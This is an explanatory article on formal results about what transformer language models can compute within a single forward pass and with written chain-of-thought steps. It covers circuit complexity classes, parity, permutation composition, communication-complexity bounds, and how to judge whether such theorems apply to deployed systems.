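# What formal results on transformer computation imply about reliability and oversight

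## What the theorems describe and how to test a claim drawn from them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. Theoretical computer scientists study which problems a transformer can solve and which it cannot, however well anyone trains it. Their answers are expressivity theorems, each a proof that some setting of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) computes a given function on inputs of every length, or that no setting does.

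Some people conclude from these theorems that language models must make errors or cannot check work. Others find the theorems reassuring about AI safety because, in their view, hard reasoning has to appear in readable text, where an overseer could catch a bad plan. Judging either conclusion first requires knowing what machine the theorems describe and what theorists compare it with.

### Inside a forward pass

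*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard formal model. The input is a string of n tokens. Tokens in commercial systems are words or pieces of words, but in the theory they are usually single symbols, such as 0 or 1. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position in the string, called the positional encoding. The n vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position.

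A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Position i receives the weighted average of all the values. Most models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

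Suppose all the attention scores are equal, and the value is 1 for every token 1 and 0 for every token 0. Attention then returns the share of ones in the string, and the feed-forward network can compare that share with one half. A single layer can therefore take a majority vote over its entire input, and this ability determines what kind of circuit theorists compare it with.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A longer input gives each layer more parallel work but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. Most of the impossibility results are based on this fixed number of steps.

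After the last layer, an encoder gives a yes-or-no answer, while a decoder, the type behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, produces one new token. Each position in a decoder attends only to itself and earlier positions. The decoder repeatedly appends its new token to the input and runs another forward pass on the longer string. The tokens it writes before its final answer are its chain of thought (CoT). Asked whether the string 1011 has an odd number of ones, a decoder could write the running tally 1, 1, 0, 1, using one forward pass per token, and the last token would be the answer. The formal model fixes the number of written tokens in advance as a function of n. Its decoder always picks the same next token for the same string, whereas commercial systems often draw the next token at random from the likelier candidates.

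### Circuits as the measure

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits wired into it, and the last gate outputs a yes or a no. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route a signal can take through it, and therefore the number of operations that must happen one after another. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem about strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists usually also require that a simple procedure generate the circuit for length n from n, because otherwise answers could be built into the circuits.

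Complexity classes sort problems by how fast these resources grow with n. Five matter here, and each contains the one listed above it. In the circuit classes, size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | What solves its problems | Is it smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Yes, proved |
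| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Believed, not proved |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth proportional to log n, whose gates take at most two inputs | Believed, not proved |
| Logarithmic space | An ordinary computer with working memory of about log n bits, enough for a few pointers into the input | Believed, not proved |
| P | An ordinary computer running for polynomial time | |

Constant depth is less limiting than it sounds, because TC0 includes integer multiplication, integer division and sorting, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note when they introduce these classes in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*.

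The one proved gap in the table is that AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority function, a result that goes back to work published by Furst, Saxe and Sipser in 1984. There is no comparable result above TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 = P remains open. If it were true, constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), explicit lower bounds against such circuits are known only up to a small constant depth, and strong ones are missing even at depth three. These gaps in what has been proved matter for almost every negative claim about transformers. A theorem may place a forward pass inside TC0, but concluding that the forward pass cannot solve some problem in NC1 requires the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1.

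That conjecture has wide support, but so did others that turned out to be false. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size, equals 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

The list of open problems is also getting shorter by the month. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported OpenAI's release in October of 722 manuscripts on 372 major problems, including a proof that random coin flips add nothing to what a computer can do in logarithmic space. In November OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture P ≠ NP. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.) Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational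 Complexity, 2026) that the result still gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, but Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1. Anyone who relies on a theorem that begins "unless TC0 = NC1" should check whether it is still unknown if the two classes are equal.

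### Three running problems

Parity is the simplest of the three problems that recur in this literature. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The answer is yes for 1011 and no for 1001. Parity is in TC0 and provably not in AC0. It is difficult because it is sensitive to every bit, so flipping any one of them changes the answer.

The second problem is to compose a list of permutations of five objects. For example, five cups start in the order A B C D E. The first instruction swaps the first two cups, the second moves the last cup to the front, and the third swaps the first two again. The order becomes B A C D E, then E B A C D, then B E A C D. The yes-or-no version of the problem is to decide whether the whole list of instructions returns the cups to their starting order, which this list does not.

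The obvious method carries out the instructions one at a time, but a parallel machine can go faster by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, all pairs at once, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024, and it is why the problem belongs to NC1. Barrington proved in 1986 that with five or more objects the problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into this one. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates that composed such lists would therefore show that TC0 = NC1. For four or fewer objects, TC0 circuits suffice. Huang and colleagues explain that the puzzle gets so much attention because following the characters in a story, the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a running program has the same form, a state and a sequence of changes to it.

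The third problem, connectivity, is to decide whether a graph (a set of points with links between some of them) contains a path from one given point to another. If the links are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5, there is a path from 1 to 3 but not from 1 to 5. When links run both ways, the problem is solvable in logarithmic space and is as hard as any in that class. With one-way links it is at least as hard, and still in P. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve connectivity, TC0, NC1 and logarithmic space would be the same class, which few theorists expect.

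### What a theorem quantifies over

An impossibility theorem covers a family of models, such as all transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision. Log precision means that each number inside the model is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length n, which is about 20 for a million tokens. The proof shows that for every model in the family, whatever its weights, there are circuits in TC0 that give the same answers on all inputs. If a problem lies outside TC0, each of these models must get infinitely many inputs wrong, because TC0 circuits could be patched to correct any finite number of mistakes. But the proof does not show where the first mistake occurs, and it may be on an input longer than anyone will ever type.

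To prove a possibility theorem, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the right answer on every input of every length. The proof usually constructs this setting by hand so that the transformer simulates another machine.

In both kinds of theorem, the input length can grow without limit while the model stays the same. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare this with a finite automaton, a simple machine that can process strings of any length. They add that a transformer in practice has a bounded context window, such as 256,000 tokens.

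### The test

Using an expressivity theorem to support a claim about a deployed system requires connecting a statement of this kind to a particular model on particular inputs. Six questions, asked in order, test whether that connection holds.

1. Which machine does the theorem describe? "Transformer" covers a range of mathematical objects, and small differences between them change the results. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, surveyed the field's assumptions in order to reconcile findings that seem to contradict each other. If the model's numbers may have infinite precision, it can carry out any computation at all, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) demonstrates. At the other end, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied models with ordinary floating-point numbers and no positional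 encodings. These can use only the number of times each token occurs, and even that only up to a cap, because a rounded sum stops changing after enough equal terms. They can detect exactly five a's but cannot tell whether the a's outnumber the b's. With arbitrary precision, and still without positional encodings, the two abilities trade places. The type of attention matters too. Many proofs replace softmax with "hard" attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score, although only softmax is in wide practical use.

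2. How many written steps does it allow? Theorists count these steps as a function of the input length. With none, or with a number proportional to log n, a log-precision transformer stays inside TC0; with polynomially many, transformers can solve every problem in P. The same weights can therefore fall under an impossibility theorem when the model must answer at once, and escape it when the model may first write a page of working.

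3. Does it bind at the size in use? A complexity class describes growth. For strings of one fixed length, every yes-or-no function has a circuit of depth two or three, if one tolerates an enormous number of gates, so membership in a class carries no information about that length alone. The ten rounds of merging that 1,024 permutations require would fit into a model with a few dozen layers, provided that a layer or two can do one round. The theorem remains true, because someone can always lengthen the list. Whether it constrains a given product depends on numbers that the theorem does not contain.

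4. Is it about one failure or about a failure rate? Take a device that computes parity correctly except on a single string of each length. It does not compute parity, and an impossibility theorem could apply to it. On random strings of 100 bits its error rate would be below one in 10^30. Results of the first sort are worst-case results; a claim about the share of inputs that go wrong needs an average-case result, which is a different theorem with a different proof. Fortnow draws this distinction for a much more famous conjecture in Computational Complexity: P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks handle the instances that people care about perfectly well.

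5. Does training find the solution? An impossibility theorem covers all weights, so no amount of training gets around it. A possibility theorem needs only one setting, and training may never arrive there. Huang and colleagues are among the few who have proved something about training itself. They analysed a one-layer transformer that learns by gradient descent, the standard training method, to track a changing state by writing out each intermediate state. It does learn to do so, including for permutations of five objects. How far the skill stretches depends on the task. In tasks where exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, training on short problems carried over to far longer ones. When the model followed a single object through a series of permutations, it reached only a constant multiple of the training length, because many different permutations send the same object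 to the same place and the resulting near-matches dilute the model's attention. Retraining the model on its own longer solutions, round after round, doubled its reach each time. All this holds for a tiny model on a synthetic task. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and real trained models a central challenge for the field.

6. Does the system have computation or tools that the theorem leaves out? The formal decoder has its layers and its written tokens. A product built around a language model may also run the same layers several times before each token, or call other programs. A model that writes ten lines of code and has an interpreter execute them can compose a list of permutations as long as the interpreter's memory and time allow, and no bound on the forward pass applies to the interpreter.

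### One popular sentence

The theorem behind the common summary "Transformers cannot do sequential reasoning" applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision that write no intermediate steps, or at most a number proportional to the logarithm of the input length. It doesn't cover a chatbot that reasons in writing for thousands of tokens, and the summary is false for such a chatbot. When the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input length, some setting of the weights composes permutations of five objects for lists of any length. In the small model that Huang and colleagues studied, training finds weights that do this for short lists.

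A narrower version of the claim is that a transformer cannot reason sequentially within a forward pass, without writing anything down. Questions three and four still apply to this version. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, or the share of inputs on which it fails. Training cannot remove the limit, because the bound covers all weights, but a system that gives the model an interpreter can get around it. The theorem supports only the claim that, unless TC0 = NC1, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision will be wrong about some list of permutations of five objects if it has to answer at once.

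## Check the assumptions: what a transformer computes without written steps

The limit on composing permutations applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision. Other assumptions about attention and precision put a forward pass in a different complexity class, which changes what it cannot do and how certain the limit is. The table covers models that answer without writing intermediate steps.

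| Attention | Bits per number | Class that contains the model | Parity at every length | Permutations of five objects at every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position per head | Any number | AC0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 | Possible in some versions | Impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |

The four unqualified entries all follow from the proven fact that parity is outside AC0. Composing permutations includes parity as a special case. If each 1 means "swap the first two cups" and each 0 means "leave them alone", the cups end in their starting order exactly when the number of 1s is even.

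### Copying, adding and counting

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves the result for hard attention in which each head picks one of n positions, taking the leftmost in a tie. Such a head copies a single vector, so each new vector depends on only a few old ones. After a fixed number of layers, only polynomially many different vectors can occur, and about log n bits are enough to name each of them. Finding the highest score among the n positions takes only AND, OR and NOT gates. The tie rule matters because a head that instead averages the values of all tied positions can take a majority vote, which no AC0 circuit can do.

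Softmax combines n values, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that it cannot count beyond some point if every number has a constant number of bits and the machine rounds after each addition. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, for instance, a running total that goes up in ones gets stuck at 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. Their proof treats the running total as a finite automaton, since it has only a constant number of possible values. Rounded addition also preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both. Repeating the same additions therefore makes a total settle rather than cycle, so it cannot keep track of odd and even, which requires a cycle of two.

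Commercial models use 16- or 32-bit numbers whatever the length of the input, so their precision is constant, as in the AC0 row. For a prompt of a few thousand tokens, though, log precision can describe them better, because the constant may be large enough not to matter. Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which is enough to count by ones to about 16.8 million.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that softmax transformers stay inside TC0 even if the number of bits grows like a power of n. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, studied which modelling choices matter for transformers that receive filler tokens (tokens without content that give a model more positions to compute in). For a fixed number of layers, only precision determines whether the class is AC0 or TC0. Extra width does not change the class,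 and neither does replacing softmax with the averaging kind of hard attention.

### From a forward pass to a circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the TC0 bound for log precision by rebuilding the transformer as a circuit, layer by layer. Most steps are table lookups. A function of c·log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each input and, for each output bit, one OR gate that collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates, this circuit has depth three and polynomial size. Scoring a pair of positions, multiplying a value by its weight and running the feed-forward network can all be done this way, because each takes in only a few vectors of about log n bits. The full circuit does these steps for all positions in parallel.

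Averaging takes n vectors as input, so a lookup table for it would be exponentially large. AND and OR gates cannot add n numbers at constant depth and polynomial size either, because the last binary digit of a sum of n bits is their parity, which such circuits cannot compute. Majority gates can, because with some constant inputs added, a majority gate tests whether at least k of n bits are ones, and a row of these gates, one for each k, gives the exact count. Adding n longer numbers also requires handling carries, but still takes only a constant depth a.

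One layer then needs depth 3 for the scores, a for their total, 3 for weighting the values, a for summing them and 3 for the feed-forward network. Reading the input adds another 3, so a model with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. For 96 layers that is 867 + 192a. The depth does not depend on the input length n. The model's weights are constants wired into the gates, so the argument works for any weights training could produce. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it doesn't work for a decoder that reads back its own output.

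Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, like Chiang's, assumes that the model adds up all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware rounds along the way, so the order of the additions affects the result. Li and colleagues proved the same TC0 bound under step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, whose binary point stays in the same place. They left open the case of floating-point numbers with log precision, which is closer to actual practice.

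### When the bounds are exact

A model limited to TC0 cannot necessarily solve every problem in TC0. Li and colleagues proved that if the embedding width (the count of numbers in each position's vector) can grow polynomially with n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0 with constant precision and exactly those in TC0 with log precision. Their construction also allows different weights for each input length, whereas a deployed model has one set of weights and a fixed width.

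Svete and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers without filler tokens fall short of the full classes. Attention compares every position with every other, so its parallel work grows roughly with the square of n, while a TC0 circuit may have n^10 or n^100 gates. The shortfall is already proved for transformers with hard attention that picks one position. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 result by Barceló and colleagues that these transformers cannot solve some AC0 problems. Showing that a task is in TC0 does not show that a model can do it in one pass, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what the model can compute.

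### Why five objects are enough

Barrington's proof that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1 represents truth values as instructions for moving the objects. An instruction that moves nothing stands for "false", and one that moves all five objects in a cycle stands for "true". The list "A, B, undo A, undo B" computes the AND of two statements A and B. If A is false, its two entries move nothing and the entries for B cancel out, so the objects stay where they were. The same happens if B is false. If both are true and the two cycles are well chosen, the four entries combine into another cycle of all five objects, which stands for "true". NOT takes a small adjustment, and OR can be built from AND and NOT.

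Each level of the circuit makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes a list of about n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n. With four or fewer objects, the construction stops working after a few levels because repeated combinations of the form "A, B, undo A, undo B" end up moving nothing. Algebraists call groups of permutations with this property solvable. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states that the composition problem is in TC0 for every solvable group and complete for NC1 for every other finite group.

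If a log-precision transformer could compose lists of every length in a single forward pass, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would convert it into TC0 circuits for the problem, so TC0 would equal NC1.

Chiang gives an example closer to everyday reasoning, which is evaluating a formula such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)". A transformer can check that the formula's brackets match. But deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete, so no log-precision transformer can do it at all lengths in one pass unless TC0 = NC1. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects without written steps, and accuracy mostly stayed near the 20 percent expected from guessing. However, a theorem about all lengths does not predict the score on random lists of one length.

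### Conditional limits

Nobody has proved that TC0 differs even from P, so a limit derived from the TC0 bound normally depends on an unproved conjecture. Of these conjectures, TC0 ≠ P is the safest and TC0 ≠ NC1 the boldest, because if TC0 were equal to P, it would also be equal to every class in between, including NC1.

| Problem that a log-precision transformer cannot solve at every length in one pass | Assumption |
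|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects; evaluating true-or-false formulas | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity with two-way links | TC0 ≠ logarithmic space |
| Solving systems of linear equations; deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses) is consistent | TC0 ≠ P |

Merrill and Sabharwal list "reasoning problems" that log-precision transformers cannot perfectly solve, and give the conjecture behind each one in a footnote. People who repeat a result tend to leave out its footnotes. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues state the assumption in the theorem itself. Assuming that TC0 does not contain all of logarithmic space, they prove that a majority vote over polynomially many very short chains of thought does hardly better than a coin toss on connectivity problems.

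For one problem on the list, computing the permanent of a matrix, the limit on transformers doesn't depend on the conjecture. The permanent is a sum with the same terms as the determinant but without the minus signs. Allender proved in 1999 that the most strictly uniform version of TC0 does not contain it, and Chiang's bound places transformers in that version. So no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of matrices of every size in a single pass, whether or not TC0 equals P, though this limit will affect few chatbot users.

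### Limits that depend on the size of a layer

Another group of theorems doesn't depend on unproven conjectures, because the proofs count the bits that must be communicated. They use communication complexity, the study of how much information several parties must exchange to compute something together. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, applied it to function composition. A prompt lists n people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and n people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"). The model must then give the profession of John's mother.

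The proof involves three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send him the name Helen. Faye doesn't know whose profession he will need, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log n bits if there are n possible professions. If her message were shorter, at least two different lists would produce the same message, and Xavier would answer some question wrong.

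A single attention layer is in the same situation. The position that must answer receives a weighted sum from the tokens of the profession list, with weights that cannot yet depend on who John's mother is. Each of the H heads sends d numbers plus the total of its weights, at p bits per number, for a total of H(d+1)p bits. If this is less than n log n, the layer must sometimes fail. If the shortfall is R = n log n − H(d+1)p, the layer answers at least a share R/(3n log n) of questions wrongly, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

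The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 heads per layer with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, a single layer passes on 198,144 bits, so the bound takes effect at roughly 14,350 people per list. At 20,000 people it guarantees an error rate of about 10 percent, and the guaranteed rate never rises above one third. For the bound to apply, the two lists would have to contain at least 28,700 sentences, which is far more than would fit within GPT-3's 2,048-token input limit.

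The average is over random lists, in which every profession is equally likely for every person. Peng and colleagues note that the bound weakens for more regular lists, because these take fewer bits to send. They also note that the list of mothers hardly matters to the proof. The bottleneck is that a single layer has to search the list of professions before the mother's name is available at the position doing the search. A second layer removes this bottleneck. If each entry sits at one position, as the proof allows, the first layer can fetch "Helen" and the second can fetch "doctor".

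### A root cause of hallucination?

Peng and colleagues begin their abstract by asking "What are the root causes of hallucinations in large language models", and answer with the theorem about composition. They count any answer that conflicts with the prompt or the training data as a hallucination. In their opening example, a model was told that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771, but still gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric's father.

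The theorem covers a single layer that has to answer immediately, with a list in the prompt too long for that layer. Chopin's family is not such a list, and a chatbot has dozens of layers. The theorem also doesn't apply to an invented book title or court case, which usually involves no long list in the prompt. Peng and colleagues state most of these limits in their discussion, where they say that the result breaks down for multiple layers and requires a domain larger than the layer's dimensions. They call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings".

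The paper also reports failures by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard from before January 21, 2024. In one example, Jan is born a year after Nancy, who is seven years older than John, and GPT-4 gave the age difference between Jan and John as eight years instead of six. These prompts mention three or four people. For n = 3, n log n is less than five bits, which a single number inside the model can hold. The models could also reason step by step before answering. The failures therefore fall so far outside the theorem's conditions that it cannot explain them. For models with many layers, the paper has a separate, conditional theorem about harder tasks such as connectivity with one-way links.

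### More layers, and what always means

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound for decoders with more than one layer. Their task chains L functions together. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of application, followed by the query. With each layer, the final position can fetch one more intermediate result. Earlier positions cannot shorten this process by merging neighbouring functions in advance, because nearly every step also depends on part of the query, and positions in a decoder cannot attend to later ones.

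A very small decoder with L + 1 layers can solve the task, but a decoder with L layers needs a width, which Chen and colleagues measure as H·d·p, that grows as some power of n. An encoder, whose positions attend in both directions, needs only about log L layers. The proof depends on decoder positions being unable to attend to later ones, and Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for encoders would settle long-standing open problems about circuits. The task is still within TC0, since one more layer is enough to solve it. The theorem therefore shows that depth matters, but not that every fixed depth is insufficient.

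The theorem guarantees failure only on extremely long inputs, those for which H·d·p is at most n raised to the power 1/16^L. A two-layer decoder with GPT-3's heads and 16-bit numbers has H·d·p = 196,608, so the guarantee begins at inputs of about 10^1,355 tokens, and every further layer multiplies that exponent by 16. Real models may well fail on much shorter inputs, but the proof doesn't cover those, so nobody can cite the theorem as the reason a particular model failed on a particular prompt.

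Later work extends the method. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that, on a task of this kind, even exponentially many layers of a form of attention that uses less compute cannot make up for missing full-attention layers. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves related bounds for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. It includes a warning against applying these bounds to every task that involves composition, because translating a many-step task into explicit tables of functions can make the input exponentially longer, in which case the bound no longer transfers to the original task.

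Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* summarized Chen and colleagues' theorem as "some compositional problems will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". This can mean that every model has some problem too large for it, which fits the theorem. It can also mean that every model, however large, fails on the same problem, which the theorem contradicts for its own task. In the same article, Peng explains that larger models solve harder problems but that the difficulty returns if the problems grow as well, which supports the first reading.

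### How a mismatch shows

Whether a transformer can compute parity depends on details such as its type of attention and its numerical precision. The common summary of a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn, "transformers cannot compute parity," omits both, so readers can't tell whether it is correct. Peng and colleagues repeat the summary in their introduction, but add that the limit seems to matter only for unrealistically long inputs. Hao and colleagues attribute the result to hard attention that picks a single position. It also holds for softmax attention with constant precision. However, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists recent constructions of softmax transformers with a fixed number of layers that do compute parity, using positional encodings that grow fast enough with the position.

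The other thing to check is which quantities a theorem allows to grow. In the composition theorems, the lists get longer while the layer stays the same. The bound disappears if the lists stay fixed and the model grows, so these theorems do not show that language models will never combine facts reliably, however large they become. The TC0 bound does not cover models whose depth grows with the input. Someone who cites "the mathematics of transformers" without stating the precision, the type of attention or which quantities grow has probably not checked whether the theorem applies to the system in question.

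## Count the written steps: what intermediate reasoning adds

The limits on a forward pass assume that the model answers immediately. Most of them weaken or disappear when the model can write intermediate tokens first, and how far they weaken depends on how many tokens it can write.

### From the last layer back to the first

Within a forward pass, each layer uses only the output of the layer below it, so a result that first appears in the last layer cannot be used further in that pass. Once the decoder has written the result as a token, the token enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can build on it. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can therefore run about 96,000 layers in sequence. However, each token carries little information from one pass to the next, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

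For the parity of 1011010, the model writes a running tally.

| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each written digit depends only on the digit before it and the next input bit. If the two are equal, the model writes 0; otherwise, it writes 1. A lookup table for this rule has four entries, however long the string is. The last digit is 0, so the number of ones is even.

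For permutations of five objects, the model writes the arrangement reached so far, such as B A C D E. With 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible instructions, the table has 14,400 entries. This table too stays the same size as the list of instructions grows.

Li and colleagues tested whether writing intermediate steps helps a model because it reads its own results back, or only because worked examples give it more information to learn from. They trained some small transformers to write the intermediate arrangements and read them again. They trained others to predict the same arrangements at the matching input positions, but never gave them the arrangements as input. Only the models that read their own results back composed permutations of five objects well.

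### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial numbers of steps

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved lower and upper bounds on what a transformer can compute by writing intermediate steps. A log-precision transformer that writes t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, does in t steps. An ordinary computer can simulate the transformer on an input of n tokens in time roughly proportional to n² + t², because it has to run n + t forward passes, and in each of them one position looks at no more than n + t others.

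| Written steps on an input of length n | What log-precision transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a number proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and nothing that takes much more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a finite automaton can solve by reading the string once with a fixed amount of memory. Examples include parity and checking whether a list of permutations returns five cups to their starting order. A linear number of steps is probably not enough to recognize all context-free languages, a larger class that describes nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. If it were, a computer could parse any such language in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known general method is slower, taking about as long on a string of length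 n as multiplying two n-by-n matrices.

The literature gives two upper bounds on what transformers can compute with a logarithmic number of intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal placed it within logarithmic space, while the August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta places it within TC0. Both bounds are correct, and the survey's is tighter because logarithmic space contains TC0. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a simulation generates the tokens one at a time, stores them and reuses the rest of the memory.

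Li and colleagues derive the tighter bound using a circuit that checks every possible chain in parallel. With two possible tokens and 20 steps, there are about a million chains. For each token in a chain, the circuit tests whether the model would have written it after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes every test, and the circuit returns the answer at the end of that chain. When the number of steps is proportional to log n, the number of chains is only a power of n, so the circuit keeps its constant depth and polynomial size. With n steps there would be 2^n chains, and the circuit would be far too large.

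Merrill and Sabharwal left open the possibility that a logarithmic number of steps might be enough for undirected graph connectivity. The parallel check rules this out unless TC0 equals logarithmic space. By the same argument, a model with constant precision stays within AC0, so it cannot compute parity even with a logarithmic number of steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal's result for polynomially many steps was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. The half of their proof that shows what transformers can compute assumes that attention averages over the highest-scoring positions and excludes the current position, and that the transformer uses a slightly generalized form of normalization. Their upper bounds on what transformers can compute hold without these assumptions.

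Li and colleagues linked the number of steps to circuit size instead. A transformer with constant precision can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. Suppose a circuit computes "x₂ and not x₁", and the input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. The model first writes 1 for "not x₁", then reads that token and x₂ and writes 1 for the whole expression. The positional encoding specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are, so the model needs a different encoding for each circuit. The theorem therefore allows a different model for each input length, and it covers more than P because the circuits can have answers built into them.

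### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape of cells that can grow without limit, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies a new state, a symbol to write and a move left or right, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. A transformer has no tape, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each written token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. The model uses this history to reconstruct the part of the tape it needs.

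Suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and has taken five steps.

| Step | Symbol written | Move | Cell (not part of the token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | right | 0 |
| 2 | b | right | 1 |
| 3 | c | left | 2 |
| 4 | d | right | 1 |
| 5 | e | left | 2 |

To take step 6, the model needs to know which symbol is under the head.

1. It adds up the past moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The sum is 1, so the head is at cell 1.
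2. It finds the last step at which the head was at that cell. The head was there at steps 2 and 4, so the answer is step 4.
3. It reads the symbol written at step 4, which is d.

A feed-forward network then looks up the rule for the current state and the symbol d, and the model writes the next token. If the machine has never visited the cell, the model uses the original input symbol if the cell is on the input tape, and a blank otherwise.

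Attention computes averages, so the first step returns the sum of the moves divided by the number of positions, which changes with every token. Merrill and Sabharwal remove this divisor with normalization, an operation in every transformer that rescales vectors. They represent a number x by the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), rescaled to length one. Dividing x and 1 by the same number doesn't change the rescaled vector, so averages taken at different positions become comparable. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 when the numbers are equal and smaller otherwise. A head that picks the highest score can therefore find every earlier step at the same cell, and an extra term in the score favours the most recent one.

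### Softmax attention

This lookup is hard to do with the softmax attention that real models use. The dot product is 0.99 for the numbers 2 and 3, but for 100 and 101 it is only about five billionths less than 1. Softmax would give the two cells almost the same weight unless the model multiplied its scores by an enormous factor. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent so small a difference from 1.

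*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lookup by simulating a counter machine. This machine stores a few whole numbers instead of a tape and can only raise them, lower them and compare them with zero, yet it can compute everything a Turing machine can. Each written token names one change to the counters. A counter's value depends on how often each kind of token has occurred, and softmax attention with equal weights measures each kind's share of the tokens. To check whether a string has an even number of ones, the machine starts with the number of ones and keeps subtracting two. The string 1011010 has four ones, so the model writes "subtract two" twice, reaches zero and accepts. With an odd number of ones, the counter would go from 1 to −1 and the machine would reject.

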